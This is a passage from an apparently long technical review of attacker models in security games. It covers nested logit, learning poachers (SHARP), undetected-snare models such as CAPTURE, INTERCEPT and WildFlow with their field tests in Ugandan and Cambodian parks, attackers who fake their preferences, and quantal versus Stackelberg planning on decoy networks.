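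The assumption of fixed disturbances can be wrong. Haile and colleagues list several studies in which a single distribution did poorly across games, possibly because errors grow with the stakes. They therefore suggest a test that closes one option and keeps the payoffs of the others fixed. Closing it should never make a player less likely to choose any of the others. An attacker who has seen the coverage suits this test well, because the experimenter can close one gate without changing the coverage of the rest.

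### Two identical doors

Suppose a station and a museum are equally attractive to an attacker, so the logit formula gives each half of the attacks. If the modeller then lists the station's two identical doors as separate targets, the formula gives each of the three targets a third. The station now receives two-thirds of the attacks, even though nothing about it has changed.

The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the logit formula, the odds between two options depend only on those two, so the museum must remain exactly as likely as the first door however many other doors there are. The formula has this property because it draws an independent error for each target, whereas an attacker who overrates the station would overrate both of its doors.

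Listing a target n times multiplies its odds by n, which is equivalent to adding ln(n)/λ to its expected utility. At λ = 0.76, listing it twice adds 0.9 points and listing it ten times adds 3, in games where rewards run from about 1 to 10. The distortion matters most where a defender protects many copies of one asset, such as identical servers. Rahman and colleagues list it among the limits of their study, since both of their simulated networks contain the same eight known software flaws. An attacker who misjudges one flaw is likely to misjudge it on every machine that has it.

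Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, replace the formula with nested logit, a model that economists already used to study choices such as how to travel. The modeller sorts the targets into groups, and the attacker picks a group and then a target within it. For each group n, let W_n be the sum of exp(λU_j) over its targets. He chooses group n with probability

W_n^σ_n / Σ_m W_m^σ_m,

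and then uses the ordinary logit formula inside the group. The new parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 for each group, and at σ = 1 everywhere the model is the ordinary logit. If the station and the museum are separate groups with the same σ, the station's share is 2^σ/(2^σ + 1). That is 67% at σ = 1, 59% at σ = 0.5, and close to 50% when σ is near 0. Lowering σ also makes the attacker less sensitive to differences in value between groups, so λ has to rise to compensate.

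Mai and Sinha also show how to compute the defender's plan. Their algorithm divides the guards among the groups, solves each group separately, and searches for the best division. It took about 40 minutes for 400 targets on eight processor cores. In simulations with σ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1, a defender who planned for an ordinary logit attacker lost significantly more than one who planned for nested logit. The simulated attackers followed nested logit by construction, so the results show how much a defender would lose by ignoring groups if real attackers think in groups, but not whether they do.

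Nested logit conflicts with the conditions that made QRE refutable. With σ near 0, each station door gets about a quarter of the attacks and the museum gets half, although all three have the same expected utility. This violates monotonicity, which requires equally good targets to be attacked equally often, so every regular QRE sends two-thirds of the attacks to the station. To avoid that result, a modeller has to let errors be correlated and justify the groups and the values of σ in some other way. An experimenter could show players the same gate twice, estimate σ from their choices, and test whether it predicts their choices when the gate appears three times.

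## Attackers who learn, differ or pretend

All the models so far give the attacker a fixed rule. If the coverage and payoffs stay the same, so do his attack probabilities, whether or not a guard caught him yesterday. That is reasonable for someone who attacks once, but poachers, fare dodgers and pickpockets come back, and they may learn from what happened last time. An attacker who knows that the defender studies past attacks may even try to mislead her.

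### Five rounds against the same players

Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, had the same people play a security game repeatedly over several weeks. Players acted as poachers setting a snare in a park of 25 cells, where nine rangers each protected one cell. Players could see every cell's coverage, penalty and reward. The reward was the number of animals in the cell, minus an allowance for the distance the poacher had to walk. Four layouts spread the same 96 animals across the park in different ways, and about 38 people completed all five rounds for each combination of layout and defence plan.

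The researchers had no data before the first round, so the defender played maximin. After each round they refitted a model to the attacks so far, computed the best coverage against it and invited the same players back. They compared SUQR, which applies the logit formula to a weighted sum of a cell's features, with two versions for attackers who differ from one another. Bayesian SUQR fits a separate set of weights to every attack. Under robust SUQR, the defender plans for whichever fitted set would be worst for the defender. All three used the S-shaped response to probability described earlier, because without it the fitted weight on coverage was positive. Kar and colleagues prove that a defender who relied on a positive weight would stop randomising, which here means guarding nine cells all the time and the other 16 never.

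In the second round, all three models did significantly worse than maximin. On one layout, the defender lost 5.26 points per attack with the SUQR plan and 0.18 with maximin. On another, SUQR did better than maximin from the third round, but it took all five rounds to make up the early loss. The other two models never made it up. Bayesian SUQR, on which researchers had originally built the anti-poaching system PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), did worst. A likely reason is that a single attack is very little evidence for estimating several weights.

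Kar and colleagues blame the early losses on the narrow range of the data rather than the amount. Under the maximin plan, players saw only a few different coverages, so the fitted weights were unreliable for the coverages in the next plan. Sinha and colleagues later warned of the same problem.

### Why past success entered the model

Players also reacted to their own results. Of those whose snare had succeeded, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those the rangers had caught. Cells counted as similar if they had similar coverage, animals, penalty and distance.

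A fixed response rule can't produce this gap. The computer placed the rangers anew each round, so escaping once didn't make a player safer in a similar cell the next time. A logit attacker would consider only the new coverage and payoffs.

However, some of the gap may not come from learning. A player who always picks lightly guarded cells will often succeed, and will keep returning to similar cells whether or not he succeeds. A cleaner test would compare players who attacked the same cell in the same round, some of whom the rangers happened to catch.

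SHARP, the model that Kar and colleagues proposed, adds past results to SUQR. For each kind of cell, it subtracts the number of failed attacks in a round from the number of successful ones and divides by the total, which gives a score between −1 and 1. The average score A over all rounds then changes how much each feature counts:

Û = (1 − dA)(w₁·f(x) + w₄·distance) + (1 + dA)(w₂·animals + w₃·penalty),

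where f is the S-shaped function of coverage. After a run of successes, the coverage and the walk put the poacher off less, and the animals attract him more. In one of the paper's examples, a cell where every attack succeeded in the first round goes from a utility of about −0.3 to a little over 0.8, which roughly triples the odds of another attack.

The number d controls how much the defender trusts these results. It is 1/4 after the first of five rounds and rises to 1 after the fourth. For cells unlike any that players have seen, SHARP uses the scores of the five most similar cells.

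SHARP did significantly better than every other plan, including maximin, and its advantage was clearest in the early rounds. On the layout where SUQR lost 5.26 in the second round, SHARP lost 0.10. A version of SHARP that gave the data full weight from the start (d = 1) beat SUQR but lost to standard SHARP, so part of the gain came from caution about early data rather than from a better account of how poachers learn. SHARP also did best in a later experiment with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

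### Thieves on the metro

A pickpocket decides where to go as he travels and can change his mind when he sees a police officer. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* tested this kind of attacker with 167 online players, who collected stars from six metro stations while two officers patrolled three stations each. Players knew how often an officer was at each station, but saw an officer only when they met one.

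The fitted λ of the plain logit model was 0.36. At this value, a station worth three more points attracts three times as many players, which is far from random when stations hold between 2 and 10 stars. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* calls this λ extremely low because zero means random choice, but that ignores the scale of the payoffs. The prediction errors are more informative. As a share of the observed choices, the total error was 86% for perfect rationality, 79% for the logit model and 72% for SUQR. It fell to 68% for a SUQR model that weighted probabilities along an S-shaped curve, compared each station's stars with those at the current station, and used different weights when the player could see an officer.

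When the researchers later added terms for the last result, failure at a station cut the odds of staying there by 62%, while success raised them by only 16%. Leaving after a failure can be sensible in this game because the officers travel between stations, and one the player has just met may still be nearby. In the poaching game, the rangers' positions were independent from round to round, so the same reaction was a mistake.

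### Poaching that rangers never find

In an online game, every choice a volunteer makes is recorded, but rangers miss many snares. Suppose poachers set snares in each of two cells in 40% of months. Rangers patrol the first cell often and find the snares there three times out of four. They seldom visit the second and find the snares there one time in four. Their records therefore show poaching in the first cell in 30% of months and in the second in 10%. In a model fitted to these records, the first cell would look far more attractive to poachers than the second, and it could look as if patrols attract poachers. If the rangers then moved patrols from the second cell to the first, the gap in the records would widen and appear to confirm the model.

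*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models two probabilities. The first is the probability that poachers attack a cell, which depends on the cell's features, how much rangers patrol it and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. The second is the probability that rangers find evidence of an attack if there is any, which depends on patrol coverage and the terrain. The model assumes that rangers may miss an attack but never record one that did not happen.

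CAPTURE also gives each cell its own attack probability, whereas quantal response divides a known number of attacks among all the targets. Separate probabilities suit a park, where nobody knows how many poachers there are. However, guarding one target more heavily shifts attacks to the others under quantal response, but not in CAPTURE. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stronger patrols reduced poaching in a cell and shifted the risk to neighbouring cells. Quantal response correctly predicts that attacks move to other targets, but it does not account for distance.

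Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. For elephants, buffalo and hippos, CAPTURE scored 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. SUQR had done well in the laboratory but was only slightly better than guessing at predicting real poaching. CAPTURE without the link to past attacks still scored 0.71, so most of the improvement came from its other changes.

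Its estimates were less convincing than its rankings. For one season, the fitted weight on patrols was −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols affected poachers more in 2014, but a tenfold change in one year could equally mean that the records contain too little information to estimate the weight.

### Decision trees

Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, found a deeper problem in CAPTURE. The records show only the product of two probabilities: that poachers attack a cell, and that rangers find the attack. A cell that poachers attack 40% of the time, where rangers find a quarter of the attacks, produces the same records as a cell that they attack 10% of the time, where rangers find every attack. CAPTURE could therefore predict the records reasonably well and still be badly wrong about the attacks. It sometimes rated 80%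 of the park's cells as almost certain targets.

Their replacement, INTERCEPT, uses five decision trees instead of the logit formula. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no rules about things like terrain, animal density and distance to roads, and INTERCEPT flags a cell if at least three of the trees do. Two of the trees give false alarms less weight than misses, because a cell with no recorded attack may still have had one. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cells where rangers had recorded an attack, and recall is the share of cells with recorded attacks that the model flagged.

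| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| INTERCEPT | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The table is somewhat unfair to CAPTURE, which predicts probabilities. The researchers converted these to yes-or-no answers with a crude cut-off, flagging every cell above CAPTURE's average prediction. But INTERCEPT also scored higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off, by 0.45 to 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015. That score measured how well the models predicted what rangers would find.

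Kar and colleagues call the move from logit models to decision trees a paradigm shift. The evidence supports them on forecasting. Planning is harder, because the defender needs to know how poachers would respond to coverage that the park has never tried. Decision trees give little help with this because they contain no theory of choice.

### Field tests

Rangers tested INTERCEPT for one month in two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely patrolled. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten unset antelope snares and one active snare. They made 25 finds in all, against a historical average of 2.3 a month. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, and the historical average was probably low because there had been so few patrols. More patrols in a neglected area will usually find more, whether or not a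 model chose it. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

In a longer test in the same park, rangers went to 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low risk. The test lasted eight months according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020) and five according to Kong and colleagues. Xu and colleagues consider this test more convincing, though only 9% of the areas were high-risk.

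They then ran larger tests with three levels of risk in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In Murchison Falls, rangers found poaching in 38 cells. In Srepok, where 72 rangers protect 4,300 square kilometres, they removed more than 1,000 snares in a month. They found no poaching in the Srepok areas rated low-risk, although they patrolled them about as much as the others. This is the strongest field evidence that such models can separate dangerous areas from safe ones. It doesn't test quantal response, because the model uses machine learning without a formula for the poacher's choice.

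That model handles undetected snares by treating some records as more reliable than others. If rangers find a snare, there was certainly poaching, but if they find nothing, the record is more reliable the farther they walked. Xu and colleagues train several classifiers, each of which keeps every record of a snare but ignores "no poaching" records from cells where rangers patrolled less than some minimum distance.

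Kong and colleagues return to the two-step approach and apply it to each visit. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing snares and rangers have a 50% chance of finding them on a visit, two visits that find nothing reduce the chance to about 10%. Their model, WildFlow, generates a risk map for all the cells together, so a change in one can affect its neighbours. Similar generators start from random noise, but WildFlow starts from the prediction of a simple linear model because parks have too little data to train it otherwise.

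Kong and colleagues again scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. WildFlow averaged 0.41 in Murchison Falls, against 0.38 for the best competing model, and 0.21 in Queen Elizabeth, against 0.19. They have not yet tested WildFlow in the field.

Among the rival models, logistic regression ranked first in Queen Elizabeth and second in Murchison Falls, ahead of several neural networks. Its weighted sum closely resembles SUQR's. All the models in this comparison included a detection step. SUQR's poor performance in the park may therefore have been due more to its few features and its assumption that the records were accurate than to its simple formula.

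Kong and colleagues train on at most three years of records, even where a park has 20, because changes in prices, staffing and land use make older data unreliable. A defender who fits λ or SUQR weights to a long history faces the same problem.

### Attackers who fake their preferences

A defender who does not know an attacker's payoffs can learn them by watching which targets he chooses. In 2019, Jiarui Gan and co-authors showed that the attacker can manipulate her by choosing targets as if he had different payoffs.

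In the two-target example, an honest attacker earns 0.8, because the defender learns his prizes and covers A 80% of the time. Suppose he instead behaves as if both prizes were 1. She then covers each target half the time, and he attacks A. This fits the pretence, because an attacker with equal prizes would be indifferent between A and B. He earns 2 per attack, and her average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

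Covering each target half the time is also her maximin strategy, which she could have computed without observing any attacker. Gan and co-authors found that such manipulation normally leads to this result, so the defender gains nothing by trying to learn.

An attacker can deceive a defender who knows his payoffs if she estimates λ from his attacks. Suppose a perfectly rational attacker acts as if his λ were 1 while she covers A 70% of the time. He has to attack B 38% of the time, which lowers his average payoff by 0.19 per attack. She concludes that he is careless and lowers her coverage of A to 66%. If he then attacks A every time, he gets 1.36 per attack instead of the 0.8 he would have got at 80% coverage. The extra 0.56 from one such attack makes up for his losses on about three attacks made while pretending.

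The defender could keep refitting λ, and the attacker would then have to keep pretending, but he would still benefit. By always imitating an attacker with a λ of about 2, he would earn 1.18 per attack on average, and she would lose 0.40 instead of 0.20.

Most of the poachers in a park may be sincere. Thanh Nguyen and co-authors (2020) studied a single deceptive attacker who controls only part of the attacks, and found that he could still gain significantly and leave the defender worse off. In the example, suppose 70% of the attacks come from sincere and perfectly rational attackers, who all choose A when its coverage is 70%. If the deceiver makes the other 30% of the attacks on B, the fitted λ drops from infinity to 1.7, and the defender's best coverage of A falls to about two-thirds.

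Deception seems a more serious threat from an organised gang than from individual poachers, because a poacher who sets a snare in a bad place to mislead the defender bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with every other poacher. The attacker also has to know how the defender uses her data, and to expect to keep attacking long enough to profit. None of the park studies above looked for deception, so how common it is remains unknown.

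Dropping the logit formula does not protect the defender from attackers who pretend either. The neural network of Żychowski and Mańdziuk makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses, but it learned from simulated attackers who never pretended. As De Nittis and Trovò note, the proof that three coverages are enough to learn an attacker's parameters also requires that he does not adapt.

### Defences against pretence

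Gan and co-authors proposed that the defender commit in advance to a policy that sets her coverage for each kind of attacker she might learn she faces. She can choose the policy so that an attacker gains nothing by pretending to be another kind.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker's prize at A is either 4 or 1, and that his prize at B is 1. If he behaves as though his prize at A were 4, she covers A 80% of the time, as before. If he behaves as though it were 1, she covers A 51% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker whose prize at A really is 1 then slightly prefers B, so one whose prize is 4 must also attack B to pass as that type. That earns him 0.51, less than the 0.8 he gets by being honest. The defender loses 0.51 instead of 0.50 to an attacker whose prize really is 1, but she avoids losing an extra 0.3 to an impostor. The calculation is harder with more possible types, since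 the attacker might instead pretend that his prize is 2, but Gan and co-authors give a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy.

In 2021, Andrew Butler, Nguyen and Sinha proposed another defence for cases where the data may be false. The defender works out which kinds of true behaviour could have produced the manipulated attacks and plans for the worst of them.

The simplest defence against false attacks is to learn nothing from attacks. Maximin uses only the defender's own payoffs, so false attacks cannot change her strategy. In the example, she loses exactly 0.5 per attack whatever the attacker does. However, she also cannot take advantage of his real mistakes or of knowing what he wants. In the experiments with eight gates, maximin scored about 0.9 points per attack less than BRQR.

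The Nash coverage of 80% also does not depend on the attacker's past behaviour, but it does depend on his payoffs. It is safe from pretence only if the defender learned those payoffs from something other than his attacks, such as counts of animals or the price of ivory. If she inferred them from his attacks, he can manipulate the Nash coverage just as he manipulated the SSE coverage. When the coverage is safe, it limits him to 0.8 per attack. She still gives up any gain from his errors, and against a logit attacker she loses the same 0.5 as under maximin.

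### Errors from limited memory

Quantal response treats the attacker's errors as noise, drawn afresh for each choice. Xinming Liu and Joseph Halpern suggested in 2023 that some apparent errors are the best a player can do with limited memory. They modelled a ranger and a poacher as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton changes state in response to results, and its current state is its only memory.

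With enough states, the automata learned to play the Nash equilibrium. With fewer states, they tended to visit each site in proportion to how often a rhino was there, which psychologists call probability matching, and they avoided sites where something bad had happened, such as a ranger catching the poacher. Liu and Halpern saw the same habits in online volunteers, and found that building them into an automaton with little memory improved its results. Behaviour that looks irrational can therefore be a sensible way to use limited memory.

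Choice frequencies alone can hardly distinguish probability matching from quantal response. Suppose a rhino is at the first of two sites on 70% of days and at the second on the other days. A poacher who matches probabilities goes to the first site 70% of the time and finds a rhino on 58% of days, although he would find one on 70% of days if he always went there. A logit poacher with λ = 2.1, who values a rhino at 1, also goes to the first site 70% of the time. With the same λ, the two models' predictions of how often he goes there stay within six percentage points of each other as long as the rhino is there on 50% to 90% of days.

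The order of an attacker's choices better separates noise from limited memory. If noise is independent from one choice to the next, being caught at a site does not make a poacher more likely to leave it. A poacher with a short memory may well leave, which fits the reactions to success and failure in the poaching game. The defender can estimate λ and rely on it if errors are noise, but errors that come from limited memory may shrink as the attacker gains experience or starts to keep notes, and coverage designed to exploit them will then slowly stop working.

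## Planning for error when the model of the attacker is wrong

Attackers who learn from experience or rely on a short memory do not follow the logit formula, and a defender can rarely tell how far they depart from it. Rahman and colleagues argue that she should plan against a logit attacker even if the formula is inaccurate. Their argument rests on a weakness of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), which assumes that the attacker breaks ties in her favour.

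### What a tie costs

In the two-target example, a logit attacker facing the SSE coverage of 80% splits his attacks evenly, so the defender loses 0.5 instead of the 0.2 that the SSE calculation predicts.

Rahman and colleagues give a general formula for the difference. Let T be the set of targets that tie for best under the SSE coverage, and let D_t be the defender's expected utility from an attack on target t. The SSE calculation gives her the highest D_t in T. Against a logit attacker with a large λ, she gets close to the average, so the calculation overstates her payoff by

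Δ = max_{t∈T} D_t − (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} D_t.

In the example, Δ = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Δ is zero only if all the tied targets are equally good for the defender. As λ grows, the probability of an attack on a target outside T approaches zero. The targets in T are equally likely to be attacked at every λ.

Every regular quantal response function splits exact ties evenly. *Monotonic Maximin* gives an example with one guard and three targets, in which the SSE coverage makes each target worth 1.05 to the attacker. If he picks the second, as the SSE assumes, the defender gains 3.5, but if he attacks either of the others she loses about 7.5. With an even split she loses 3.8 on average. Human attackers do not split ties evenly, but in the gate experiments they did not break them in the defender's favour either.

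The SSE's convention that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor cannot be applied with several defenders, because each would want the attacker to choose a different target. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) attributes the high sensitivity of earlier solutions for such games to how they handle ties.

### Why a tiny adjustment is not enough

The usual defence of the SSE, that the defender can break the attacker's tie between targets with a tiny change in coverage, can fail even against a perfectly rational attacker. Guo and colleagues tested it in random games where guards had to follow fixed schedules. Across ten settings with 400 to 800 targets, 18% to 38% of games had an SSE payoff higher than the defender could secure with any tiny change in coverage.

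Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar obstacle when a defender with a limited budget plants rewards, such as fake hosts on a network, to mislead an attacker. They prove that a plan robust to ties exists if the defender can reach her best payoff without spending the whole budget. This plan also protects her against quantal errors.

The adjustment has to be large enough to change a logit attacker's choices. To draw 90% of attacks to A in the two-target example, the defender has to make A better for him than B by 2.2/λ points, which means reducing A's coverage by 0.44/λ. At λ = 5 the reduction is about nine percentage points, which leaves A with the 71% coverage that was best against him. At λ = 1 it is 44 points, which hurts her more than it helps.

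The necessary adjustment shrinks as λ grows, which is the idea behind Rahman and colleagues' convergence theorem. Part of the theorem holds in every game, namely that the defender's payoff in the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) cannot exceed her SSE payoff in the limit as λ goes to infinity. The attacker then chooses only among his best targets, so her payoff is an average over them, while the SSE assumes he attacks the one that is best for her. The two payoffs converge if she can get arbitrarily close to the SSE payoff while leaving him a single best target.

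The two-target example meets this condition, but one of Guo and colleagues' games does not. It has four targets and one guard who must follow one of four schedules. The defender's SSE payoff is −1/3, but the most she can guarantee is −1/2.

The theorem is about the payoff from the best quantal coverage, and the payoff from the SSE coverage does not improve as λ grows. At λ = 100, the defender loses 0.21 with the best coverage of A, about 79%, but still loses 0.5 with the SSE coverage of 80%.

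A defender can get the same smooth behaviour without the logit formula. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker choose any target whose payoff is within δ of his best, and the defender plans for the choice that is worst for her, much as in COBRA. Under a mild condition, her payoff rises steadily to the SSE payoff as δ falls to zero. In the example, she covers A with probability 0.8 − δ/5 and loses 0.2 + δ/5, for δ up to 1.5. However, Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best plan is NP-hard in general games.

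### Decoys on a computer network

Rahman and colleagues tested the argument on a game from Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception*. A defender places a decoy on one node of a network, and the decoy catches the attacker if he picks that node. The network has five cyber nodes and three physical ones, such as an industrial controller. Each node has a real software vulnerability, and the payoffs come from public severity scores. Rahman and colleagues added a 16-node version with backup servers and paired gateways, in which several nodes share the same flaw.

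The defender loses between 10 and 100 points when an attack succeeds and gains between 5 and 50 when she catches the attacker, before counting the costs of decoys and attacks, so she expects to lose heavily under any plan. With the newer of two versions of the severity scores, the SSE calculation for the 16-node game gives her an expected payoff of −76.92. Five nodes are equally good targets for the attacker, and an attack on the one that is worst for her would give her about −78.2. Against logit attackers, she gets between −77.41 and −77.45.

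The main test allowed the defender to be wrong about λ. She planned for one of six values from 0.5 to 50, and the attacker's actual λ was one of the same six. With two networks and two versions of the scores, there were 144 cases, and the quantal plan beat the SSE plan in all of them. In the main 16-node game, its advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points and averaged 0.19.

The defender's guess was right in 24 of the 144 pairings, so the quantal plan was the best possible there by construction. The other 120 pairings are better evidence of how the plan performs when the guess is wrong. A wrong λ also cannot reverse the result in the two-target example, because any coverage of A strictly between 50% and 80% draws more than half of a logit attacker's attacks to A and keeps the defender's loss below 0.5.

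Quantal planning has only a small advantage in the main game because the tied nodes are almost equally bad for the defender. With the older scores, nine nodes of the 16-node network tie, and her payoffs when they are attacked range from −63.1 to −91.7. The SSE plan then gives her about −80, some 17 points below its calculated value, while a quantal plan for λ = 2 gives her −65.5 against an attacker with that λ. The benefit of quantal planning therefore depends mostly on how much her payoffs differ across the tied targets, which she can check before choosing a plan.

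The tests are less informative about human error than their values of λ suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite human studies that typically found λ between 0.5 and 2, but those studies used payoffs of at most 10 points, while an attacker here can win up to 100. Since λ is a rate per point, the 0.55 to 0.76 that fitted volunteers in the gate game would be roughly 0.1 on this scale. Even the least precise attacker in the 144 pairings is much more precise than that, so the simulations mainly show what happens when a nearly rational attacker faces a tie.

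### The gains of 46% to 175%

Rahman and colleagues also report that quantal planning improved the defender's payoff by 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the 16-node game. These figures do not match the utilities in their tables. In the main game, the defender averages −77.44 with the SSE plan and −77.25 with the quantal plan for λ = 2, an improvement of about 0.25%. The gain reportedly stayed between 84% and 88% when the scale of the costs changed, but a gain that large would cut a loss of 77 to about 11. Even with the older scores, the improvement from −80 to −65.5 is about 18%.

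The paper gives only percentages for the 25 variations and normalises the payoffs separately for each one, which may explain the mismatch. Percentages of utility are also unreliable because they depend on where zero lies, so the absolute margins are a better guide. Adding 77 points to all the defender's payoffs in the main game would not change anyone's decisions, but it would turn the improvement of a quarter of one percent into one of 43%.

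### Attackers outside the logit family

A harder test is an attacker whose errors do not have the logit form. Rahman and colleagues tested a single quantal plan, for λ = 2, against 18 simulated attackers on the 16-node network with the newer scores. An ε-greedy attacker chooses a target at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise picks his best target. A satisficing attacker accepts any target close enough to the best one. A level-1 attacker assumes the defender places the decoy at random and best responds to that. The table shows the defender's payoffs against some of the 18 attackers. Rahman and colleagues changed the costs slightly for this test, so the figures differ a little from those above.

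| Attacker | SSE plan | Quantal plan (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, λ = 2 | −78.08 | −77.91 |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | −78.08 | −77.89 |
| Satisficing, picks the option worst for the defender | −78.87 | about −77.8 |
| Level-1 | −77.55 | about −77.8 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.25 | −71.31 | −71.49 |

The quantal plan did better than the SSE plan against 12 of the 18 attackers and about equally well against two. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 against the level-1 attacker and three ε-greedy ones. The sizes of these losses suggest a single cause. The level-1 attacker happens to choose the node that the SSE plan is designed to make him choose, which gives the SSE plan an advantage of about 0.24. Against an ε-greedy attacker with ε = 0.25, the advantage is three-quarters of that, or 0.18.

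The SSE plan therefore does better only when the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor. In the two-target example, she loses 0.29 to a perfectly rational attacker if she covers A 71% of the time. If she covers it 80% of the time, she does better only if he breaks the tie by attacking A more than about 85% of the time.

In all these simulations the defender knew the attacker's payoffs exactly. The Gaussian test covers random errors that are independent across targets, but not a defender who has misjudged the attacker's priorities. In the two-target example, this kind of mistake also favours the quantal plan. If the prize at A is 3.9 rather than 4, a perfectly rational attacker facing 80% coverage there goes to B, and the defender loses 0.8. Under the quantal plan's 71% coverage, he still prefers A as long as the prize there is above about 2.4.

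MATCH and COBRA also avoid relying on favourable ties, and in the two-target example they recommend almost the same coverage as the quantal plan. Rahman and colleagues tested neither, although their worst-case satisficing attacker is the kind these methods are meant to guard against. Their results support making some allowance for ties, but they do not show that the logit formula is the best way to do it. The results also come from simulated attackers who strike once, on two networks built from the same eight vulnerabilities.

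### Planning without a single λ

A defender who doesn't trust any single estimate of λ can plan for a range of values. The Bayesian approach gives each value a probability and maximises her average payoff. The maximin approach maximises her payoff against whichever value is worst for her. Rahman and colleagues applied both to their six values, with equal probabilities for the Bayesian plan, and the results were practically identical. In the main game both averaged −77.22, against −77.25 for the plan that assumed λ = 2. All three plans beat the SSE plan at every λ.

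The approaches differ more in the two-target example. The table uses the same six values of λ.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 50 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Assume λ = 5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Best on average | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Best against the worst λ | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The worst λ for the defender here is 0.5, because a careless attacker is hard to influence. Compared with averaging over λ, planning for a careless attacker improves her result by less than 0.01 if she faces one and worsens it by 0.07 if the attacker is precise. Averaging is therefore the better choice unless she is nearly sure that the attacker is careless. In this example, a single reasonable guess at λ does as well as the average.

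Both approaches still assume that some logit attacker in the range is the right one. In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe add that averaging requires data on how common each type of attacker is, and that planning for the worst type tends to be too cautious. They propose keeping one quantal model but putting an interval around each target's attractiveness and planning for the worst combination. If λ is 5 in the example and the weight exp(λU) for each target may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the defender should cover A 66% of the time, which limits her loss to 0.37. With 71% coverage she could lose 0.41.

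The rule in *Monotonic Maximin* does not use λ, and the simulations that tested it also show that logit plans can be too optimistic. In games with 12 targets and unrelated payoffs for the two players, the SSE plan had an average predicted payoff of 4.09 for the defender, but she got −0.05 against the worst attacker who still chose better targets at least as often as worse ones. A logit plan had a predicted payoff of 0.67 and earned her 0.05, so its forecast was much closer but its payoff was hardly better. The rule can also fail to single out one plan. In the two-target example, every coverage of A from 50% to 80% has the same worst-case loss of 0.5.

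Uncertainty about payoffs calls for a similar method. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, combine payoff uncertainty with uncertainty about the attacker's rationality, his observation of the coverage and the defender's ability to carry out her plan. If a perfectly rational attacker's prize at A could be anywhere from 3 to 5, the defender can cover A just under 75% of the time. The attacker then does better by attacking A for any prize in that range, and the defender loses about 0.25.
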